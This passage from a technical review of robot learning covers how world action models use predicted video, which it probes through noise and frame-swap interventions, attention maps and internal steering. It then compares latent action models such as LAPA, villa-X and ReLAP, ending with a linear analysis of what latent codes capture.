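Suppose the demonstrated command is 1.0 and the network would output 0.8 without the future. If the future adds 0.1, then $u$ is 0.03 and the action improves. If it adds 0.6, then $u$ is −0.12, because the command moves in the right direction but overshoots to 1.4. An error like that could ruin a task that needs precision, such as pressing a stapler.

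The researchers trained a small extra network to correct harmful changes, which reduced the two large losses from 54 to 6 points and from 34 to 14. Another small network determines whether a video is worth generating before any video exists. On RoboTwin, the resulting policy skipped the video for 75.5% of its action chunks, so a viewer would have had no plan to inspect for those chunks.

To find out which part of the predicted future the actions depend on, researchers have to alter its contents rather than block all of it.

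### Adding noise to the future and reversing its order

The Samsung-led team altered the predicted future inside its joint and bidirectional policies as they ran. Each policy represents the future as two slots of video latents, the compressed form in which the network processes frames. The team changed these slots in two ways and left the slot for the current camera image unchanged.

The first change mixed each future slot with fixed noise, at strengths of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50. The team preserved the mean and variance of each channel, so the altered latents had roughly the same overall statistics as unaltered ones. The second change swapped the two slots during the last 25%, the last 50% or all of the denoising process. The table gives the effects of each change at its strongest, with ranges covering the two policies.

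| Change to the future | Test | Change in predicted actions | Loss of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise at strength 0.50 | Both benchmarks | Under 1% | Not substantial |
| Slots swapped throughout | RoboCasa-GR1 | 2.30–2.41% | 6.08–11.08 points |
| Slots swapped throughout | LIBERO-Plus | 12.79–14.36% | 24.24–32.37 points |

The swap changed the actions while the weights, camera image and instruction stayed the same, so these policies use their predicted futures at run time. The same test on GR-1 or Fast-WAM would not have changed the actions, because those policies compute them without access to future frames. Even the 2% change on familiar tasks came with a clear drop in success, perhaps because small errors accumulate or a slightly misplaced gripper misses its object.

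The team concludes that the actions depend mainly on the temporal order of the predicted future and are largely unaffected by errors in its exact content, but the experiment is too limited to support such a strong conclusion. If the conclusion is correct, whether the frames show the right objects in the right places hardly affects the robot, so checking this would reveal little about what the robot will do.

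### What the two changes can distinguish

Noise at strength 0.50 leaves much of the original content intact. If the mixture is an equal average of the latent and independent noise with the same variance, it still correlates at about 0.71 with the original. The policies were also trained to recover clean video from mixtures of video and noise, so they should be unusually good at extracting information from noisy latents. The result establishes that they tolerate moderate noise, but not that they would tolerate a clear video of the wrong action, such as an arm reaching for a bowl instead of a cup.

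Swapping the slots changes what each one shows as well as the order of the pictures. Suppose a gripper is 10 cm from a cup, and the two slots show it at 6 cm and then 2 cm. Moderate noise makes both pictures less clear but leaves the gripper near those positions. After a swap, the gripper appears at 2 cm and then at 6 cm. A network that reads the exact position from each slot would respond strongly to this change, even though the policies supposedly tolerate errors in exact position.

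The two slots can only be reordered by swapping them. Each slot probably covers several frames, because the video encoder compresses frames in groups. If so, the swap would reverse the order of the slots but leave the motion within each one running forward, a combination that no real video contains.

The policies may therefore fail because the altered future is unfamiliar rather than because they follow it. The reported figures show how much the actions changed but not in which direction. If the actions followed the swapped future in the cup example, the gripper should move toward the cup too soon or start to back away. If the unfamiliar latents merely disrupted the network, the errors should have no such pattern.

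Some of the evidence favors the team's interpretation. Two slots from the same short video share most of their background, so a swap mainly changes the parts that move. It still had a much larger effect than noise spread over the whole image. The swap had a larger effect on LIBERO-Plus, but noise had little effect there too, which suggests that unfamiliar scenes don't simply make the network easier to disrupt in general. The policies may depend more on the predicted motion when the current image is harder to interpret.

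Another experiment in the same study suggests that part of this sensitivity comes from how the encoder represents video. The team replaced real input frames with earlier ones from the same recording. Success fell more for policies whose encoders combine several frames into each latent, as Fast-WAM's type of encoder does, than for policies whose encoders process every frame separately. Policies that encode frames separately might therefore respond less to a change in order, even if they use the predicted future just as much.

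The study's only check on real-robot data compared the causally interleaved policy with the unconditional one on recordings from DROID, without repeating the intervention. Their mean squared errors in predicting the recorded actions were 0.0666 and 0.0730, respectively. The interleaved policy's lower error agrees with the simulated results on unfamiliar scenes, but this check again compares separately trained policies, and no robot executed the predicted actions.

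Replacing the predicted future with one from another recording would be a cleaner test of whether its content matters to the policy. *WALA Learning Executable Latent Actions from Action-Labeled Demonstrations and Action-Free Videos* (2026) uses this kind of replacement to test the reverse, whether predicted futures depend on latent actions. It replaces the latent actions with those from another episode of the same task, those from a different task, or zeros. In one example, the swapped latent actions made the wrong parts of the predicted scene change, while zeros left the scene almost still. Latent actions from other episodes are values the network normally encounters, so unfamiliarity is a less likely explanation for their effect. A replacement video could still conflict with the current image, for example by showing a cup that isn't on the table.

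Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Use Imagination*, altered different parts of a longer predicted future in a joint policy based on Fast-WAM. They ran five long tasks on a real robot, such as packing objects and handing over a plate, and measured how much each alteration lowered the completion of each stage. Altering the middle and distant future lowered completion more while the robot searched for or approached an object, whereas altering the near future lowered it more during grasping, placing and handover.

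The influence of a predicted frame varies over the course of a task, and an average over all stages can hide this variation. For example, a frame predicted far ahead might show a cup on a shelf but have little influence on how the gripper closes around the cup.

### Attention maps and interventions

Another way to study a policy is to make a map of where its action network directs its attention. Such a map is cheap because the network computes the attention weights anyway. For one attention operation, the output is

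$$y = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on token $i$ and $v_i$ is the information that the token contributes. A map shows the weights but not the contributions. If one token has a weight of 0.9 and contributes 0.1, it adds 0.09 to the output. A token with a weight of only 0.1 that contributes 5 adds 0.5. Later layers may also amplify or ignore either one.

An intervention accounts for these later effects because researchers measure the final action. One common version is activation patching, which *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) explains with a pair of inputs that differ in one respect. For example, researchers might run a policy once with the instruction "pick up the cup" and once with "pick up the bowl". They then repeat the bowl run, but copy in one internal value from the cup run. If the arm now turns toward the cup, that value carries information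 that affects the choice. Each position requires another run, so a full map of a large network takes a lot of compute.

*Making Foresight Actionable* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses attention maps and interventions to study a world action model for a humanoid robot. When the robot was told to put a banana in a box, the generated video looked plausible, but much of the action network's attention was on the idle left hand and the table instead of the place where the right hand would meet the banana.

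The researchers then replaced individual tokens in the video network's hidden features and measured how far the predicted action moved. In one example, the most influential region covered a person in the background when the replacements were mean values, but the whole background had a strong effect when they were zeros. A viewer could not have known from the video that a bystander was influencing the robot's movement.

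However, the action network read hidden features that the video network computed from pure noise, as in the single-pass designs described earlier. It did not receive the finished video. In early tests, features from pure noise gave better control than features taken after four denoising steps.

The bystander example is also less typical than it might seem. The heat map rescales its values so that the most influential region always looks brightest, however small its effect. Across a set of annotated scenes, Qiu and colleagues also divided the change in action after disturbing the hand-object region by the change after disturbing a sample of background tokens. The last column gives this ratio for a version of the policy with their proposed fix.

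| Replacement for the tokens | Original policy | Policy with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value | 8.41 | 10.31 |
| Tokens from outside the region | 8.36 | 10.19 |
| Zeros | 1.95 | 2.82 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.99 | 1.01 |

When tokens were replaced with mean values, the hand-object region already had about eight times as much influence as the background in the original policy. When tokens were shuffled instead, the region had no more influence than the background. The result depends heavily on the replacement method, so a single heat map is weak evidence about what usually controls a robot.

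*Dynamic Forcing* (2026) ranked visual tokens by their estimated contribution to the action and suppressed the top nine. As a control, it also suppressed ten random groups of nine tokens, with the same distribution over cameras and time steps, and averaged the results. Suppressing the top-ranked tokens changed the actions more in all five tested versions of the policy. Without the control, suppressing any nine tokens might have explained the change.

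### What changed after alignment with DINOv2

Qiu and colleagues suspected that the video network's features contain too much detail about color, texture and background clutter. Their fix, called AGRA, trains these features to resemble those of DINOv2, an image network whose features separate objects and surfaces more cleanly. For each position $i$, training adds the loss

$$L_{\text{AGRA}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\big(P(h_i),\, y_i\big)$$

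where $h_i$ is the video network's feature, $y_i$ is the DINOv2 feature for the same place, $N$ is the number of positions, and $P$ is a small network that converts one kind of feature into the other. The cosine is 1 when two features point in the same direction, so the loss is lowest when they match. In the default version, the researchers apply it to the eighth of the video network's 28 layers.

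On familiar objects, success on the real robot rose from 34% to 80% over 50 trials. It rose by 27 points in tests that required the robot to choose the right object or container, 32 points with new objects, and 32 points with changes in appearance. In simulation, with a tenth of the usual data, success on familiar tasks rose only from 58.4% to 61.8%. Qiu and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the simpler simulated backgrounds and to the original policy's tendency to grasp the object and then let it slip, which better visual features could not prevent.

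The large gain on the real robot suggests that the policy had trouble extracting useful information from its video features. It does not show that the bystander or other background details caused the original failures. The two policies were trained differently, so this comparison has the same weakness as the earlier ones. Success more than doubled, while the ratio for mean values rose by about a quarter. The new features may have helped mainly by locating objects more accurately.

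The experiment also does not show that the actions follow the predicted future. Hidden features describe the current scene too, so a policy that used only the present positions of the hand and the banana could have a high ratio and a good success rate.

In another version of the policy, with the video network frozen and only the action network trained, the action network tended to rely on the robot's joint readings and ignore the video features. This version still succeeded in 52.9% of familiar simulated tasks, compared with 58.4% for the original policy, so a respectable success rate is poor evidence that a policy uses its video features.

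### Steering a policy along internal directions

Most of these interventions disrupt a policy, and it is hard to tell whether the cause is lost information or unfamiliar input. In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) instead tried to improve policies by changing their internal values. Random damage is unlikely to make a robot more successful, so consistent improvement is stronger evidence than disruption that the altered values matter in the expected way.

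The researchers studied three disturbances: a changed camera angle, a changed starting position for the gripper, and random noise in the camera image. For each one, they collected pairs of internal states and subtracted one from the other. With image noise, for example,

$$d = x_{\text{clean}} - x_{\text{noisy}}$$

where each $x$ is a long list of internal values from the same layer and denoising step. The difference $d$ is a direction from the noisy state toward the clean one. For the gripper, the researchers compared successful attempts with failed ones, because the policy could often cope with the changed position.

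They then tested whether a flat boundary could separate the two kinds of state. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate a small number of examples, so they first reduced the data to the three dimensions in which the differences varied most. Clear separation in those three dimensions suggests that the network represents the disturbance in a simple, consistent way.

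Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT showed clear separation, but LingBot-VA showed little or none. Cosmos-Policy uses one network to predict actions together with future images and joint readings. DiT4DiT and LingBot-VA both have separate video and action modules, so this difference in architecture alone does not explain the result. The directions also varied between tasks. Some groups of tasks shared a direction, but the researchers found none that worked for every scene.

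The simplest form of steering adds the average direction to the internal state while the policy runs:

$$x \leftarrow x + \gamma\, d$$

The steering strength, $\gamma$, is hard to choose. Under image noise, Cosmos-Policy succeeded in 26.6% of trials without steering and 67.4% with $\gamma$ at 0.1. Its success rate fell to 32.6% at 0.15 and to zero at 0.2.

Hong and colleagues therefore designed a method with feedback. It first measures how far the current state already extends along the desired direction. In simplified form, the correction is

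$$u = K\,(\beta - d^\top x)\, d$$

where $\beta$ is the target, $d^\top x$ is the current value along a direction $d$ of length one, and $K$ controls the response. If the target is 5 and the current value is 4.8, the correction is small. If the current value is 3, it is ten times as large. The method chooses $K$ to balance the remaining error against the size of the intervention, using a linear approximation of how each layer affects the next.

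The table gives average success on disturbed LIBERO tasks. The researchers often calculated the direction on one task and used it on others.

| Policy | Disturbance | No steering | Fixed steering | Steering with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy | Camera angle | 46.0% | 49.3% | 59.3% |
| Cosmos-Policy | Gripper position | 61.3% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Cosmos-Policy | Image noise | 26.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |
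| DiT4DiT | Gripper position | 65.7% | 65.8% | 71.7% |
| DiT4DiT | Image noise | 15.6% | 43.3% | 48.9% |
| LingBot-VA | Camera angle | 48.0% | 41.0% | 51.0% |
| LingBot-VA | Gripper position | 72.0% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| LingBot-VA | Image noise | 59.0% | 38.0% | 56.0% |

The large gains under image noise are well beyond the statistical uncertainty of about four or five points for each average, but the six-point gain for DiT4DiT with a changed gripper position could be due to chance. LingBot-VA gained little or nothing, as its weak separation had suggested. That comparison is flawed, however, because the researchers found no useful task groups for LingBot-VA and reused the ones from Cosmos-Policy. They also averaged internal values over all positions in the image before looking for directions, which could hide a feature that appears in only one place.

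The directions distinguish clean images from noisy ones, or successful attempts from failed ones, but do not represent a plan such as grasping the cup by its handle. The experiments are therefore evidence about how a policy copes with disturbances, and only indirect evidence about whether its actions follow a predicted video.

Whether these results show that the video matters depends on where the researchers intervened. In Cosmos-Policy, they altered every latent output except the action chunk, so the effect must have reached the actions through the other outputs. Those include predicted images and joint readings, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. In DiT4DiT, the researchers altered only the action module, so the gains are no evidence that the video matters. In LingBot-VA, they steered each module separately, and steering the video module helped no more than steering the action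 module.

Hong and colleagues measured whether the robot completed its task but not whether the predicted video became more accurate. Steering in the action module could correct the robot's movement while the video still showed the old mistake. A viewer might then reject a plan that the robot would no longer follow.

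## Learning latent action codes from unlabeled video

The other route from unlabeled video to robot commands is to train the policy to predict latent actions, which engineers then ground in real commands. The policy does not need to predict images.

### How a latent action model works

A latent action model trains on pairs of frames taken from the same video a fixed interval apart. Its inverse dynamics model serves as an encoder $E$, and its forward dynamics model as a decoder $D$:

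$$z_t = E(x_t, x_{t+H}), \qquad \hat{x}_{t+H} = D(x_t, z_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the frame at time $t$, $H$ is the interval, $z_t$ is the code, and $\hat{x}_{t+H}$ is the decoder's version of the second frame. Training reduces the reconstruction loss

$$L = \lVert x_{t+H} - \hat{x}_{t+H} \rVert^2$$

which adds up the squared errors over all pixels. The loss contains no action label, because the second frame serves as the correct answer.

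The encoder sees the second frame, which the decoder has to predict, so a large enough code could simply contain a copy of that frame. The decoder could then ignore the first frame and still bring the loss close to zero. *VideoWorld* (Ren, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for restricting the code to a fixed list of values. A 12-bit code has only 4,096 possible values, while an uncompressed color image of 256 by 256 pixels takes up about 1.6 million bits. Since the decoder already has the first frame, such a small code is most useful for describing what changed.

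The loss weights each change by how much it alters the image, regardless of whether it matters for control. Suppose moving the arm to the left changes 2,000 pixels by 80 brightness levels each, while closing the gripper changes 50 pixels by the same amount. Encoding the arm's movement then reduces the loss 40 times as much as encoding the gripper's. With few codes, the model may describe the arm's movement in some detail and leave out the gripper's. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) observe in *villa-X* that gripper movements and rotations of the hand are subtle in pixels but critical for control.

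### From video games to robots

Early work on latent actions used video games. Edwards and colleagues published ILPO ("imitating latent policies from observation") in 2018. LAPO, by Schmidt and Jiang, followed with the design described above. Its policy learned to output latent action codes, and another component translated them into the game's real controls. Genie, from 2024, used such codes to make video interactive. A person selects a latent action, and the model generates the next frame.

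*Latent Action Pretraining from Videos* (Ye, Jang and colleagues, 2024) adapted Genie's latent action model to robots. The paper's method, LAPA, uses this model to label video for training a vision-language-action model (VLA).

### How LAPA trains a policy

LAPA's first stage learns the codes through vector quantization, which replaces a list of numbers with the closest entry in a codebook. The encoder computes one list of features for each frame and subtracts the first from the second. It then selects the entry

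$$z = \arg\min_{c_k} \lVert d - c_k \rVert^2$$

where $d$ is the difference and $c_k$ is entry $k$. If $d$ is (0.9, 0.2) and the codebook contains (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the encoder selects (1, 0), which is about 0.22 away.

Selecting an entry makes training difficult. A slight change in $d$ usually leaves the selection the same, so the loss gives no indication of how to improve the encoder. During training, LAPA therefore gives the decoder

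$$\hat{d} = d + \frac{\lVert d - z \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert}\, v$$

where $v$ is random noise. In the example, this moves $d$ by 0.22 in a random direction. The decoder learns to cope with an error as large as the one caused by rounding to the nearest entry, while the encoder still receives a useful training signal. Early in training, LAPA also replaces entries that the encoder rarely selects.

In most of the experiments, each code consists of four tokens, each with eight possible values, which gives $8^4 = 4{,}096$ possible codes, or 12 bits. OpenVLA, the VLA that Ye, Jang and colleagues used for comparison, selects one of 256 bins for each of seven command dimensions. That gives $256^7$ possible commands, about $7 \times 10^{16}$, or 56 bits. A LAPA code also summarizes 0.6 seconds of robot video or 2.4 seconds of human video, so it can describe movement only coarsely.

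In the second stage, the trained encoder labels every frame with the code for the change that follows. A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters then learns to predict the code from only the current frame and the instruction. This is behavioral cloning with codes in place of an operator's commands. The predictions come from a latent head, a single layer added to the end of the network. *ConLA* (2026) changes how the encoder learns its codes but keeps this second stage, including the single-layer head.

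The third stage uses robot demonstrations with recorded commands. Engineers replace the latent head with a new one that outputs robot commands and train the language model further. Zheng and colleagues point out that the original codes have no explicit role when the robot runs. An operator therefore cannot read them before the arm moves. Ye, Jang and colleagues also tried LAPO's approach of keeping the latent head and translating its output, but a new head gave better results. They suggest this is because the policy network is so large.

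Pretraining LAPA on the largest robot collection took 272 hours of processing on H100 chips, compared with 21,500 hours on slower A100 chips for OpenVLA. Adjusting for chip speed, Ye, Jang and colleagues estimate that LAPA needed 30 to 40 times less computation. The small number of codes may make them easier to learn, but the choice of vision-language model also matters. When the researchers trained LAPA's base model on real commands, it reached its best accuracy in three passes through the data, while OpenVLA needed 30.

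### LAPA's results in simulation

The first tests used Language Table, a simulated benchmark in which an arm pushes blocks across a tabletop. Each method pretrained on many recordings without commands and then learned from 1,000 simulated recordings labeled with commands. The comparison included UniPi and VPT. VPT trains an ordinary inverse dynamics model on the labeled recordings and uses it to estimate commands for the rest. A final version pretrained on the true commands instead. The table gives success rates with familiar objects and combinations.

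| Pretraining | Pretrained on simulated video | Pretrained on real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| UniPi | 22.0% | 13.6% |
| VPT | 44.0% | 18.0% |
| LAPA | 62.0% | 33.6% |
| True commands | 77.0% | 64.8% |

When pretrained on simulated video, LAPA achieved about three quarters of the improvement that pretraining on true commands gave over no pretraining. When it was pretrained on 440,000 recordings of a real robot and tested in simulation, it achieved just over a third of the corresponding improvement. Latent actions still transferred better than VPT's estimated commands here, but true commands helped much more.

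LAPA's advantage over VPT also depended on how much labeled data was available. In another test, with 7,000 labeled recordings of one type of task, LAPA scored 73.2% across all task types and VPT scored 72.0%. VPT did better on new objects and combinations, scoring 60.8% to LAPA's 54.8%.

UniPi's low scores were measured on a small reconstruction with a video model that can train on four graphics processors. On Language Table, it often generated incorrect plans for longer tasks. In a different simulator, with an arm that takes seven-dimensional commands, its plans were fairly accurate, but its inverse dynamics model learned from only 100 labeled recordings, and UniPi succeeded in 1.3% of trials. In the same test, LAPA reached 57.3%, VPT 51.0%, and the version pretrained on true commands 63.5%.

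### LAPA on a real robot

The tasks on a real Franka arm were to knock over an object, cover one with a towel, and pick one up and put it in a sink. Each policy learned from 450 labeled demonstrations, then made 54 attempts with new combinations of objects, new objects or new instructions. Scores included partial credit, such as half a point for reaching the right object without knocking it over.

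LAPA and OpenVLA were pretrained on the same 970,000 robot recordings, but LAPA did not use the commands. LAPA scored 50.1% and OpenVLA 43.9%. Counting only completed tasks, LAPA succeeded in 19 of 54 attempts and OpenVLA in 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two policies also started from different vision-language models. In a comparison that used the same base model and a smaller robot dataset, Bridge, LAPA scored 36.8% and the version pretrained on true commands scored 32.6%. Bridge was recorded on a different arm from the one used in the tests, and Ye, Jang and colleagues suspect that the labeled version had adapted too closely to the Bridge arm's commands.

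LAPA scored 34.0% after pretraining on human video alone, while a policy with no pretraining scored 21.2% and OpenVLA pretrained on Bridge scored 30.8%. This is good evidence that unlabeled video of hands can help a robot arm. The advantage over OpenVLA is less informative, because the human videos included 6,655 clips of objects being knocked over and Bridge included only two such clips. LAPA's policy may have benefited as much from seeing the right task as from its training method.

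Grasping was LAPA's main weakness. On the pick-and-place task, LAPA reached the correct object in 15 of 18 attempts but completed the task in only five. OpenVLA reached the correct object in 12 and completed the task in nine. Most of LAPA's failures came from closing the gripper too early. Ye, Jang and colleagues point out that a grasp happens only once or twice in each demonstration, so the labeled data may contain too few examples. The reconstruction loss could also contribute, since the gripper's fingers cover few pixels. The researchers suggest a larger set of codes might help.

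### Discrete or continuous codes

A codebook limits how precisely a code can describe movement. If eight entries were spread evenly over an 8 cm range of movement, the nearest one could be off by half a centimetre. More entries reduce this error. In *Motion-Focused Latent Action Enables Cross-Embodiment VLA Training from Human EgoVideos*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use four tokens from a codebook of 16 entries, which gives 65,536 possible codes, but they still consider their codes too coarse for high-precision tasks.

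Other methods use continuous codes, which are short lists of real numbers. These aren't rounded to a codebook entry, but even a few numbers can store a lot of information if the decoder reads them precisely enough. These methods therefore need another way to keep the encoder from copying the future frame into the code. According to *Motion Chain of Thought* (2026), one such method, CoMo, computes differences between frames early in the network and trains the codes by contrasting examples. *CLAW* (2026) uses adversarial training to limit how much the code stores about the future frame's appearance.

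Praveen, Rouzbayani and colleagues (2026), in *ReLAP*, limit each code to 16 numbers and add noise. For each number, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and training draws a random value from that range. A penalty discourages the encoder from making the range too narrow. In its standard form, the penalty for one number is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

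The penalty is zero when $\mu$ is 0 and $\sigma$ is 1, in which case the number is pure noise. Reducing $\sigma$ to 0.1 makes the number more precise but raises the penalty to about 1.8. ReLAP gives this penalty a very small weight, so the limit of 16 numbers may restrict the code more than the noise does.

Published results do not clearly favor either discrete or continuous codes. On the LIBERO benchmark, Praveen and colleagues list 65.7% for LAPA and 95.2% for UniVLA, which use discrete codes, and 80.1% for CoMo and 97.9% for ReLAP, which use continuous ones. These systems also differ in their networks and training data, so the differences in score cannot be attributed to the type of code alone. villa-X combines the two types. It learns a codebook but gives its policy the list of numbers stored in the selected entry, so the policy predicts continuous values even though the encoder can produce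 only a fixed set of them.

### Predicting pixels or features

LAPA's decoder has to reproduce textures and lighting along with the movement. UniVLA instead predicts DINOv2 features of the later frame, and ReLAP predicts features from V-JEPA 2.1, a network trained on video. Both keep the feature network fixed. The loss has the same form as before but compares features instead of pixels, so the weight of a change depends on how much it alters the features.

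The LARY benchmark, which measures the error of linear probes that predict robot actions from latent codes, provides some evidence that using features helps. Praveen and colleagues report an average error of 0.97 for LAPA's codes and 0.63 for those of a variant called LAPA-DINOv3. Judging by its name, the variant uses features from a newer version of DINOv2, but the ReLAP paper does not explain what else changed. UniVLA also uses features but had an error of 0.87, so using them does not guarantee that a linear probe can recover the action from the codes.

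Xu, Zhang and colleagues also predict DINOv2 features, but they learn separate codes for movement and background. Segmentation software marks the hand or robot arm in each training image. The decoder must rebuild the marked region from the movement code and the rest from the background code. Only the movement code becomes a training target for the policy. After pretraining on human video and learning from 50 robot demonstrations per task, the policy averaged 67.7% on ten RoboTwin tasks, compared with 63.6% for UniVLA. On LIBERO, after both methods were pretrained on Bridge without labels, the policy scored 91.8% and UniVLA scored 88.1%.

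The separate codes may not be responsible for these gains. The policy's action network also receives DINOv2 features of the current scene directly, instead of the vision-language model's image features. When Xu and colleagues removed this input, the scores fell to 62.8% on RoboTwin and 85.4% on LIBERO, slightly below UniVLA's. The improvement therefore seems to depend on the DINOv2 input.

### Grounding the codes in robot state

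LAPA grounds its codes only in the final stage, when the policy learns from recorded commands. villa-X starts earlier and uses robot data to shape the codes themselves. Its latent action model has a second decoder that predicts the robot's future joint or gripper states and its actions:

$$(\hat{q}_{t+1},\dots,\hat{q}_{t+K},\ \hat{a}_{t+1},\dots,\hat{a}_{t+K}) = P(q_t, z_t, c)$$

where $q_t$ is the robot's current state, $K$ is the number of steps, and $c$ identifies the dataset and how often the robot receives commands. A code that omits the closing of the gripper might still produce an acceptable picture, but the second decoder would then predict the gripper's state wrongly. Human video has no recorded robot state, so training on it uses only the image loss. The codes are no longer learned entirely without action labels.

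Chen and colleagues tested this on SIMPLER, a simulator with two kinds of robot. They trained each version on a tenth of two robot datasets and all of a collection of human videos.

| Version | Google robot | WidowX robot |
|---|---|---|
| Codes grounded in robot state | 58.5% | 40.8% |
| Codes learned from images only | 57.4% | 32.3% |
| No latent actions | 35.0% | 33.1% |
| Grounded codes used in LAPA's way | 43.8% | 1.0% |

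On the Google robot, latent actions helped a great deal, but grounding them added only about one point. On the WidowX, latent actions helped only when they were grounded, and codes learned from images alone were no better than having no latent actions. Much of the gain was in stacking cubes, where success rose from 5.9% to 19.2%, and moving an eggplant, where it rose from 57.5% to 71.7%. Stacking cubes requires a precise grasp and release, so the improvement there fits the argument that codes learned from images alone underrepresent the gripper.

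The last row of the table reports results for Chen and colleagues' own network, which they trained to predict codes before replacing its output head, so it is a poor guide to how well LAPA itself performs. The original LAPA scored 57.3% on the same four WidowX tasks, although its labeled data came from successful attempts in the simulator used for those tasks.

villa-X also keeps its codes when the robot runs. One part of the policy predicts a sequence of latent actions from the image and instruction, and another part uses them to produce commands. *WALA Learning Executable Latent Actions from Action-Labeled Demonstrations and Action-Free Videos* goes further in this direction and feeds the policy's latent actions directly into the network that outputs commands. Keeping the codes does not ensure that the commands depend on them. In half of villa-X's training examples, the command network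 cannot access any latent actions, and in the rest it cannot access half of them. Chen and colleagues do this to prevent overreliance on the codes, but it also teaches the network to act without them.

Some newer methods ground their codes without robot states or commands. *RynnVLA-Latent* (2026) trains its codes to predict how points in the scene move in three dimensions, after correcting for the camera's movement.

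### Predicting several steps in a row

Most latent action models learn each transition separately, and the decoder always starts from a real frame, so a small error in one prediction doesn't affect the next. But when a robot reaches for a cup, grasps it and lifts it, each movement starts where the previous one ended. Four codes that each leave the gripper 1 cm too far left could together put it 4 cm off.

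ReLAP trains its codes on sequences of four transitions, each 0.4 seconds long. The decoder starts from the features of the first real frame and then uses its own predictions:

$$\hat{f}_0 = f_0, \qquad \hat{f}_{t+1} = F(\hat{f}_t, \mu_t)$$

where $f_0$ is the first frame's features, $F$ is the decoder, and $\mu_t$ is the mean of the code for step $t$. Training compares every predicted $\hat{f}_{t+1}$ with the features of the real frame. An error at the fourth step can thus lead to changes in the first code, because the first prediction influenced all the later ones. ReLAP also keeps the ordinary loss for individual transitions, so that each code still describes its own part of the video.

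A vision-language model then learns to predict all four codes from the current image and instruction. Its predictions must match the encoder's codes and produce the right future features when the decoder applies them in sequence. Training on robot demonstrations comes last. Like LAPA, ReLAP discards its explicit latent-action components before it controls the robot.

The resulting policy succeeded in 1,958 of 2,000 trials on LIBERO, or 97.9%. Two other latent-action methods, RotVLA and ALAM, make successive codes consistent in different ways and reached 98.2% and 98.1%. On LIBERO-Plus, ReLAP averaged 70.0%, but 20.5% when the camera moved. Praveen and colleagues suggest that the score was lower with a moved camera because the vision-language model learned to predict codes from a single camera view.

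They did not train a version without the recurrent loss, so these scores do not show how much it helped. The trained latent action model's decoder needs the codes but is much less sensitive to their order. On held-out Bridge video, replacing all four codes with zeros raised the prediction error by 77.7%, while reversing their order raised it by 4.0%.

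## Whether latent codes record actions or any visual change

Latent action models learn by reconstructing the next frame, so their codes can include both the changes that the agent's actions cause and exogenous changes, such as a person walking behind the robot or a shaking camera.

### A linear model of the problem

Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, replaced the deep networks of a latent action model with linear ones, which are simple enough to analyse exactly. An observation $o$ is a list of numbers, such as pixel values or image features. The next observation is

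$$o' = o + q + \varepsilon$$

where $q$ is the controllable change and $\varepsilon$ is the exogenous change. The encoder and decoder are

$$z = Ko + Mo', \qquad \hat{o}' = Ao + Bz$$

where $z$ is the code, which has far fewer numbers than $o$, and training adjusts the matrices $K$, $M$, $A$ and $B$. Substituting the first equation into the other two gives the prediction error:

$$o' - \hat{o}' = (I - A - BK - BM)\,o + (I - BM)(q + \varepsilon)$$

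Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers unchanged.

The next step needs an assumption, which is that the total change $q + \varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with the current observation. Training can then choose $A$ to make the first bracket zero, which leaves the loss

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert (I - BM)(q + \varepsilon) \rVert^2$$

$M$ compresses the total change into the few numbers of the code, and $B$ expands them again. The best way to do this is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most and discards the rest. The remaining loss is the sum of the variances in the discarded directions. Because $q$ and $\varepsilon$ appear only as a sum, what the code keeps depends on the size of a change, regardless of its cause.

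Suppose two numbers describe each frame, the position of a robot arm and the position of a passer-by. The arm and the passer-by move independently, with variances of 1 and 4, and the code is a single number. The loss is 4 if the code tracks the arm, because the passer-by's movement remains unpredicted, and 1 if it tracks the passer-by. Training therefore produces a code that tracks the passer-by. If the passer-by's variance falls to 0.25, the code tracks the arm instead, and the loss is 0.25.

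A code with two numbers could hold both the arm's movement and the passer-by's, and reduce the loss to zero. A linear probe could then recover the arm's movement, but the code would still contain the passer-by's.

Zhang and colleagues simulated the same two variance ratios with eight numbers describing the agent's action and another eight describing the exogenous movement. With the weaker exogenous movement, the code captured the action first, and a code of eight numbers worked best. With the stronger one, the code captured the exogenous movement first, and no code length excluded it. Random sensor noise did little harm because it adds the same variance in every direction, which doesn't change which directions vary most.

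The same ranking explains why short codes tend to omit the gripper, even when nobody walks past.

The linear model simplifies real systems by using continuous codes instead of a codebook and by adding the changes together, whereas a real passer-by may block the view of the arm. It is therefore better evidence for what the loss favors than for how much a particular network will get wrong.

### Codes that contain the current scene

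The code can also absorb part of the current scene without raising the loss. The decoder receives the current observation too, so it can subtract whatever the encoder added. In simplified form, the code and the prediction can be

$$z = (q + \varepsilon) + \alpha o, \qquad \hat{o}' = (1-\alpha)\,o + z$$

and the prediction is correct for any value of $\alpha$.

Suppose a gripper moves from 10 cm to 14 cm along a table. With $\alpha = 0$, the code is 4, the distance moved. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the code is that distance plus half the starting position, 4 + 5 = 9, and the decoder adds back half the starting position to get 9 + 5 = 14. If the gripper starts at 2 cm and moves the same distance, the code is 4 + 1 = 5, and a code of 9 would mean a movement of 8 cm. Someone who labeled 9 as "4 cm to the right" from the first example would therefore misread it at every other starting position. Identifiability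 theorems concern the conditions that rule out such alternative codes.

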